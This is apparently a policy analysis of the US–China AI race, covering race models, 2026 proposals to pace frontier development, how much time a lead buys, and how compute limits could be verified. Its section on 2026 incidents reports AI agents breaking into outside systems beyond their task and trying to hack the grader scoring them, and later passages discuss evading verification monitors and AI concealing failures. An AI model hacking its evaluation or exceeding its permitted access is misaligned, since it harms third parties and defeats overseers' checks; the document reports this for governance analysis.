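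Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own lowers the risk in the rows with an enmity of 0.5. But it raises the risk from 33% to 42% when two teams have an enmity of 1 and capability matters more than corner-cutting (µ = 2). A leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts its precautions, whereas a strong team that couldn't see its rival would assume that it was probably well ahead.

Enmity between the United States and China could be high. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Accepting that risk would imply an enmity close to 1. The model doesn't measure how high enmity actually is, so its percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

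### What changes when luck and time matter

In the 2013 model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model uses a number, m, for how decisive the race is, or how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. A state with a score advantage of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20.

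Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a few precautions then greatly improves a state's chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues also correct the earlier finding about information. Compared with states that know only their own capability, states that also know their rival's create more danger if the race is highly decisive and less if it isn't. In one of their simulations, the effect reverses when the decisiveness parameter, m, is 6. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but drop their precautions when they learn that they are close.

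Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Honest Soviet figures might have prevented that buildup. An American government that exaggerated its lead in AI to discourage China could likewise push China to build faster.

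Their model also covers a race in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. Each side then spends less on safety, because its own precautions protect it from only part of the danger. This fits AI rather well, since a Chinese system could escape as easily as an American one, and even a careful leader would still be at risk if the follower were careless.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits. A capable and very hostile one gambles on unsafe technology, and the shared danger falls if that follower catches up. This complicates Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which could relieve the pressure on American labs but still leave China close enough to gamble.

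There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. A government differs from a participant in a laboratory game, but it may well feel the same temptation.

Stafford and his co-authors find that better safety technology can backfire, because states may respond by taking more risks. If a new technique halved the chance of disaster each time a state used a system, but states used it three times as often, the total danger would rise by about half. A leader that shared safety methods with rivals would need to consider whether they would take more risks as a result.

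### Could rivals slow down together?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result for two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race or pace themselves so that AI advances no faster than safety knowledge.

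Suppose two equally capable firms would see profits grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both paced. Both would do better by pacing if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year, but each might still race if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low, can settle into either pattern when it is intermediate, and have only pacing as a stable pattern when it is high.

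The firms in this model count only their own lost profits and ignore harm to everyone else, so real companies that care about that harm should find it easier to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Much then depends on whether both governments believe the danger is large and whether they can see each other's progress.

Secrecy would make a mutual slowdown less stable, because a firm that can develop a model internally for months before its rival notices can build a bigger lead by cheating. But keeping models internal for long periods is also the leader's best protection against theft and distillation.

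### The incidents of 2026

During the summer of 2026, leading American companies had trouble controlling their existing AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their assigned task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. The damage was small, but Parrack lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity.

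Similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. These incidents involved the leading state's companies, so they are direct evidence that being ahead doesn't give a state control over its AI. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because developers might learn from early failures and fix them, or more capable AI might hide its failures better.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI was now speeding up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

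Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he isn't proposing to stop training models. His plan starts with those evaluators, then adds shared safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He considered a pause pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about serious misbehaviour. He now thinks "an extra year or two" of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

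The idea quickly gained support. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other leading American AI companies backed it, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed for an international slowdown. Some companies had already slowed temporarily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

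In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into principles for American legislation. One would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, so that people could examine it first. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Kaplan objected that perplexity is easy to game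 and misses much of what makes models capable. His objection is convincing because, in Anthropic's own figures, models improved considerably without getting much better at predicting text.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates what Anthropic's measures would achieve. In a model from the AI Futures Project, where he works, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He suspects the true figure is slightly higher. A 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the acceleration, would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

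### How much time can a lead buy?

A state could take Aschenbrenner's six-month safety delay and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. The present American lead of about seven months would shrink to about one. The table extends this calculation to longer delays, assuming that the leader makes no progress during the delay while the follower continues at its usual speed.

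| Lead at the start | After a 6-month delay | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 10 months behind | 22 months behind | 58 months behind |
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 5 months behind | 17 months behind | 53 months behind |
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 12 months ahead | Level | 36 months behind |

On these assumptions, the United States would fall behind if it alone took even one of Amodei's extra years. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be enough for one extra year, or two at the top of the range.

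Stopping completely uses up the most lead for each month gained, though. On Parrack's estimate, a leading American lab with equally good AI could do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, so it could slow to a little over half speed and still keep pace with China. If dangerous AI was one year away at full speed, this would add nearly 11 months. If it was two years away, it would add almost 22, which is close to what Amodei wants, and the lead would still be seven months at the end.

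Parrack also argues that careful development may slow progress less than it seems to. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of those delays.

This is the best argument for using a lead to make AI safe, but it has several weak points. The United States would have to prevent China from stealing or copying existing American models. All the leading American labs would have to slow down, since the others could speed up to match any lab that raced. The calculation also assumes that more chips make research much faster, which will be truer once AI does most of the research. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing to build a lead makes rivals more likely to race, so some of the time gained for safety may be lost before anyone can use it.

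Automated researchers might do years of safety work in a few months. But people would then be relying on AI to assess whether AI was safe, and if they couldn't check its work, automation might only produce mistakes faster.

Lifland argues that a year or two would not be enough to make the risk very small, even with AI's help. He thinks it would take many years and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". If he is right, slowing to China's speed won't solve the problem either, because it would add five years only if dangerous AI were more than five and a half years away at full speed.

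He would therefore pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Aschenbrenner would instead win first and negotiate afterwards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might come before an international agreement, so the leader could still go first by accepting limits itself.

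Nobody knows how many years of safety work superintelligence will require. A well-managed lead might be enough if the work takes one or two years. If it takes five or ten, the leader needs its rivals' cooperation before it reaches superintelligence, and its lead can help start those negotiations but can't replace them.

### Would the leader choose good rules?

Even a leader with full control of its AI might not want good safety rules. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States would treat a safety regime as an important goal. They point out that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A later administration might care more, but people planning to win the race can't control who will be in office when it ends.

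A leader would also be tempted to exempt itself from the norms it set. In 2011 the United States voted for a United Nations resolution that referred Libya to the International Criminal Court but exempted citizens of other countries that hadn't joined the court, including the United States. Washington could similarly insist that China stop automating AI research while American labs continued, arguing that somebody had to be able to detect and defeat cheats. That argument might be partly true, but the rule would matter most in the country with the most powerful AI, and that country would still be in danger of losing control.

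The companies that advise the leader have interests too. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government action to slow AI could mainly protect the leading companies. A rule that only the richest labs could afford to follow would reduce the number of competitors, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that fewer teams usually means less danger. But the rule would also give the remaining labs more power over everyone else.

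Control over superintelligence could concentrate power within the government as well. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could "empower *internal* dictators". Writing about China, Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It could do the same for an elected president who wanted to stay in office. Solving the control problem could therefore make the leading state more dangerous, because soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, but an AI that perfectly obeyed whoever controlled it would not.

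Measures that protect a lead make this worse. If only a few cleared staff work on secret models in guarded data centres, fewer people can notice an abuse and report it. A government that pools the country's compute in one project also removes the rival companies that might have resisted it.

Anthropic nevertheless makes a reasonable case that democracies would choose better norms than the Chinese Communist Party. It argues that the political system where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and that elected governments should have that responsibility. Voters can remove a government whose AI harms them, and courts and journalists can investigate it. China's government already uses AI to censor speech and monitor ethnic minorities, so it would be unlikely to write norms that forbid either.

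Anthropic also points to differences in safety practice. None of the 13 leading Chinese labs in its comparison had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a separate assessment, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than leading American models did. Chinese labs also often publish the weights of capable models, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. These differences favor the American side, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

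Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies would put more weight than autocracies on avoiding disaster, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. They don't show that this is true of technology races. Even with this assumption, a democracy in their model lowers its safety when it races an autocracy that cuts corners. A democracy might therefore take serious risks to win the race and then write good rules.

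Amodei hopes that a leader can improve standards through a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a good practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He says this works best for the leading company, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", so it is not worth encouraging others to join both this race and the race to build more capable AI. A leading state would face the same tradeoff on a larger scale, because rivals that might copy its good practices would also hurry to keep up with it.

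Most of the world's people would also have no say in the leader's norms. If the United States led, the roughly 96% of people who live elsewhere couldn't vote against a president whose AI rules harmed them. A coalition of democracies would represent many more people, but still a minority of humanity unless India and many other countries joined. People outside the coalition might accept a rule that required every lab, including American ones, to test for biological weapons, but they would have much less reason to accept one that kept the best AI permanently in American hands.

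## Could anyone check that others obey?

A rule that every lab must test for biological weapons achieves little unless somebody can check that the labs comply. Even a dominant state has this problem. If the United States banned automated AI research in China but couldn't monitor Chinese data centres, the ban would depend on China choosing to obey it. China could accept the ban, continue the research in secret, and end the American lead with an AI that nobody knew about.

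A leader also has to watch its rivals to decide how fast to move. An American lab that slowed to China's speed would need to know that speed, and public benchmark scores wouldn't include a secret government project. Both purposes depend on verification, which means checking whether another party is keeping to a rule.

### What is there to see?

Safety norms could cover at least four activities, and some leave far more evidence than others.

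| Activity | What an outsider might notice | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Thousands of chips, heavy cooling, constant use of power | Fairly good at large sites |
| Automated AI research | Little, because the same chips also serve customers | Poor |
| Security of model weights | Almost nothing, since a thief leaves the original in place | Very poor |
| Use of models | Public services, or effects such as a cyberattack | Good for public products, very poor inside an army |

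In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI development requires an account of how companies use their compute. Suppose a company must wait 60 days before using a new model for research. Auditors would have to confirm that the company wasn't using the model for research on its internal computers or through its own public service, and that it had no hidden chips. The check for hidden chips would be needed for almost any rule, because a company could use them to do the forbidden work.

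### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and three companies make the fast memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. The plan would also halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track, so China would have to open its own chip factories to inspection or close them.

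Many chips are already in use, however. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to their owners. Epoch has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were all as fast as an H100, they could carry out about 30 three-month training runs at once, each using 10²⁶ operations.

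Satellites can help find data centres. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

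Electricity records can also help reveal data centres, which use power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and a government could generate its own power outside those records. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, an amount that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

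Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out that a state is hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 10,000 could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten months, and one with 100,000 could finish it in about one month. A secret project as large as the ones that produced most of Anthropic's 2026 models is therefore possible, but its builders would also need to keep chip sellers, power engineers and construction workers quiet.

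### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who visit a declared data centre can count the chips, look for hidden rooms and install cameras. Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centres normally have security cameras anyway. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a remote inspection in which an auditor directs a live video tour. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

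Sensors can distinguish training an AI model from running one to some extent. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing to an AI chip and fitted a detector to the patterns of permitted work, which in this test meant sitting idle or running an existing model. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between training and permitted work, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

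The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a second test to rule them out. A more worrying weakness is that the detector can learn to treat training as normal if the operator secretly trains a model during preparation, while inspectors are recording the permitted work. It can then miss later training without any sign of trouble.

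Chips could also record their own work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an operator could tamper with them. No secure meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and four more years to get it into enough chips. The total of five and a half to eight years is far longer than any current lead.

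### What the Oxford Martin report found

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assess what states could verify now and what they could after five years of serious work. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

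| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
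| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of what a leader would want to impose is in the bottom half of the table. Harack and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic about data centres, because cryptography could let inspectors check secret work without seeing it. Suppose the United States wants to know whether a Chinese lab has trained a forbidden model:

1. Equipment in the Chinese data centre produces a short code from the data and software in use. The code doesn't reveal them, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
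2. China later sends the actual data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, then run tests that both countries have agreed on.
4. Both governments see the result, such as "no forbidden training", and nothing else.

Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the codes, though these features would have to withstand attacks by a state. The alternative is to put new devices on the network cables that record everything passing through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would sit on the connection between a data centre and the outside world.

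Harack and colleagues prefer attached devices to new features inside chips. Engineers might design, build and install the devices within months, using older manufacturing methods that both sides can inspect. Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have good reason to worry about what else an American chip contained.

The codes don't reveal hidden data centres, and the system works only if the inspected country cooperates. A leader that started developing all this only after it had won would face years of work, unless its AI could do the work much faster.

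### People on the inside

Automated AI research is hard to recognise from a lab's electricity use, but someone working in the lab would probably notice it. Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and has committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access.

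Bank supervisors have legal authority to inspect, whereas Anthropic's evaluators need its invitation. Such access is limited. Anthropic could, for example, redact much of what METR found in its review. Beijing seems unlikely to give American evaluators free access to its labs. It might accept Chinese evaluators, but then Washington would have to trust them.

Evaluators would also need records to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips and publish the share of their compute that goes to improving AI. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% under a slowdown. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, the error is acceptable for many purposes but not trivial, since 6% of American compute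 is more than half of China's total.

Whistleblowers and spies can find what a company leaves out of its records. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible within a year. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would protect employees who report AI dangers, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Employees in China would take a much greater risk by reporting them. This method also becomes weaker over time as automation reduces the number of people a project needs, leaving fewer potential informants.

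Intelligence agencies can monitor other states without their permission, and IFP wants American agencies to track foreign AI chips much as they track nuclear material. These agencies would be indispensable if a crisis came before better verification tools were ready. But they can also be badly wrong, as the CIA was about when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb.

### The MIRI draft agreement

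*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, combines most of these methods in one design. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement together.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones are unrestricted. The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10²³, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of such proposals. Other proposals would set the ban as high as 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. They differ because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous.

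To enforce the limits, governments would find existing chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster couldn't break the ban by itself. But it could pass 10²² operations in less than three weeks without the approval the draft requires.

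Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and would visit less often once better technology allowed it. They would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then perhaps action to disrupt its project.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead and that neither government currently wants it. The agreement is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's plan, because the rivals would agree to stop before anyone won. But if the United States won and wanted to prevent other superintelligences, it would need much the same inspectors and chip registers.

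### How a compute limit wears away

A compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve sixfold each year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues use. The difference matters a great deal for a rule meant to last decades.

About 1,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. The table shows how much compute it would take to train an equally capable model in later years.

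| Years after the limit begins | Operations needed, at 3× a year | Operations needed, at 6× a year | H100s for a one-month run, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 170 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 28 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 5 |

At the sixfold rate, the 16 chips that anyone may keep would be enough for the run after about two years and four months. Three months later, the run would need fewer than 10²² operations and would no longer require approval. At the threefold rate, the chips would be enough after about three years and nine months, and the run would no longer require approval after about four years and two months. If AI-driven research doubled the speed of progress from the sixfold rate, the chips would be enough after 14 months.

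A ban that stayed at 10²⁴ would also permit better and better models. With sixfold annual progress, it would take a little over two and a half years for a model trained at the limit to match one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but then they would have to detect smaller sites. A project that needs 10,000 H100s today, roughly what a satellite can spot, would need only 1,000 after 15 months.

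Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make AI more capable or undermine the inspections. This could slow the erosion considerably, since the sixfold estimate comes from years when thousands of people were free to look for better methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for suspicious job changes. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods.

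But research ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. The limit on chips, which inspectors can check fairly well, would last only as long as the limit on research, which they can't check well. Once AI could do much of the research itself, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. The agreement was therefore meant to begin before then, but by late 2026 that was already becoming harder to achieve.

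### Who gets to inspect whom?

A victorious state might inspect everyone else while keeping its own labs closed. The NPT is partly like this, because the five recognised nuclear powers can largely avoid its inspections. One-sided inspection protects the leader's secrets and lets it avoid arguments about its own behaviour. But it also gives other states a strong reason to obstruct inspectors, as Iraq did after 1991, and the leader has to keep threatening them for as long as the rules last.

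Inspection can threaten a state's security as well as embarrass it. A map of its data centres also serves as a list of targets, and inspectors who examine its AI may learn how its army uses it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) shows how this affected nuclear talks. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year left underground tests legal.

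Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections when both sides were subject to them. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. A comparable arrangement for AI would open American labs to inspection too. This could hurt the leader more than inspectors at a factory gate hurt the Soviet Union, because an inspector who learned a new training method could help a rival shorten the lead by months.

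Daley thinks a leader would have little reason to accept monitoring if it expected its advantage to become lasting and decisive. Two rivals that each doubted they would gain such an advantage might both welcome advance warning of the other's large training runs. Mutual inspection is therefore most likely while the race is undecided, and one-sided inspection is possible only if one side wins. The neutral data centre in the Oxford design would help with a mutual agreement because it reveals less to each side about the other.

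A leader can also inspect its customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that it could sell chips only to buyers who accept video tours and audits, and use those inspections to practise the methods that a later treaty would need. This takes no military power, but it doesn't cover chips made by Huawei.

### Could superintelligence do the inspecting?

Someone who expects superintelligence to transform warfare might also expect it to solve verification. It could compare every satellite image with shipping records and intercepted messages, and notice when a building listed as a supermarket used too much electricity to be one. It might also break into a rival's computers to check compliance directly. The leading state could then verify compliance without the rival's consent.

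IFP describes a more cooperative version called "AI inspectors". A trusted AI would examine the other side's secret systems, report only whether they broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. This could remove much of the conflict between checking and secrecy.

AI would also help people hide things. It could write convincing false records, divide training among many small sites, or find algorithms that need fewer chips. If the follower were six months behind, its AI might be nearly as good at concealment as the leader's was at detection. If it were much further behind, the leader would have a real advantage, but even a superintelligence needs evidence, and a hundred chips in a container with its own generator may produce very little. Better analysis would also let inspectors learn more secrets from each visit, so Daley expects states to resist inspections.

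China would have to let an American superintelligence into its most sensitive computers and trust it not to copy their contents or leave anything behind. It would also have to trust the superintelligence's findings. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, so the Chinese government could reasonably fear that an American machine would report a violation whenever Washington wanted one.

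The Americans would also need to trust it. If they didn't fully control their AI, it could give them false reports that they couldn't check. A weaker AI that both countries had examined, running in the neutral data centre, seems a much better inspector. The two rivals would have to agree to build it, and a superintelligence can't replace that agreement.

Superintelligence would probably help a state with a large lead catch large violations. But it wouldn't give that state the near-certainty needed to prevent every dangerous project, especially if better algorithms kept making those projects smaller.

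### The tools in late 2026

IFP judges that none of the main verification technologies is mature, and reports that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Interest is wider, with more than 100 researchers and engineers at a meeting in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) called for more research and testing to find methods that both countries could accept.

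Engineers have begun to build small verification systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which records the network traffic of one rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the calculations to see whether the results match. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped several racks so that a government-funded team can try to defeat the checks. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so its confidence that verification is possible deserves some caution, but attacking a prototype is the right way to test that claim.

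Researchers disagree about which kind of verification to develop first. Checking that chips only run approved models is probably easier than checking that training stays within agreed limits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting nearly all the effort into the easier method, because checking limits on training would allow some training to continue.

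If governments agreed to stop training AI tomorrow, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to David (in Somerville) in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). Inspectors can confirm quite easily that a known data centre has no power. But a shutdown would cut off the businesses, hospitals and researchers who use the data centre's AI, so few governments would accept one except in an emergency.

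## Do norms spread without a dominant state?

Governments and AI companies already share some safety rules without any state having won a race to superintelligence, although no government has agreed to shut down its data centres. People who argue for a winner often assume that there would otherwise be no common rules. If some rules spread anyway, a state that races to set them takes a large risk for something it could partly have had without racing.

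### Rules that travel with markets

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains how European Union rules come to govern companies and people outside Europe. She lists five conditions for this. The EU has a large, rich market, officials who can enforce detailed rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It mostly regulates consumer markets, and consumers can't move abroad to escape a rule as investors can. Companies also often find it cheaper to make one product for everybody than to make a separate version for Europe.

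In 2022, for example, the EU passed a law requiring new phones to use USB-C sockets, and Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide the following year. Once companies follow a European rule abroad, foreign governments may copy it, sometimes because those companies want their local competitors to bear the same cost.

Political scientists have put more weight on bargaining. Stephen Krasner's 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power* looked at radio frequencies, satellites and other areas where states wanted common arrangements but disagreed about which ones. The more powerful states generally got the arrangement they preferred. Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that this power comes mainly from the size of a state's home market. Most other states follow when the United States and the EU agree on a rule, but the world gets rival standards when they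 disagree, as they did over genetically modified crops.

The EU has about 450 million people and no company at the front of the AI race, yet its AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and the European Commission's August 2025 list of signers included no leading Chinese developer.

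AI only partly meets Bradford's last condition. A company won't train a separate model for Europe, so a risk assessment done for EU regulators also covers the model used in Brazil. But a company can easily withhold a model from Europe and release it elsewhere, as Meta did with some models in 2024.

The Act also leaves out the systems that matter most in a race for superintelligence. It exempts AI for military and national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. Chinese and American army laboratories have no European customers, so they would not lose sales by ignoring the Act.

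American states have had a similar influence. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York then revised its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline. California has unusual leverage because most of the leading American labs are based there.

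Much of this formalises what the leading labs were already doing. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies. The idea then reached the European code and, a little over two years after Anthropic published its policy, had become law in two of America's largest states. This supports a weak version of the leadership argument, since the leading developers invented the practice that others copied and didn't need power over anyone for it to spread.

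The burden of compliance was also low. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. Josh You found that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

The thresholds in these laws can also go out of date. California counts a model as a frontier model only above 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic used fewer than that for most of its 2026 models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, ten times lower, but DeepSeek's R1 needed only about 4 × 10²⁴. (The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, so R1 wouldn't automatically escape.)

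Costlier rules have met more resistance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. A month later, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. So the federal government of the leading country was trying to stop some of the safety rules that US states were spreading.

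### Practices that travel with models

Exports can spread a developer's choices even where no law requires them. A ministry that buys an American "full-stack" package gets the default settings, security features and refusals that the seller chose. A seller that hosts the model can also cut off a customer who misuses it.

Chinese open-weight models spread their makers' choices too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American comparison models did. A company in Kenya or Germany that builds on such a model may pass those narratives on without intending to.

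But other developers can easily remove a choice that was trained into an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, and published the result. Open-weight models can therefore spread a practice without binding anyone to it.

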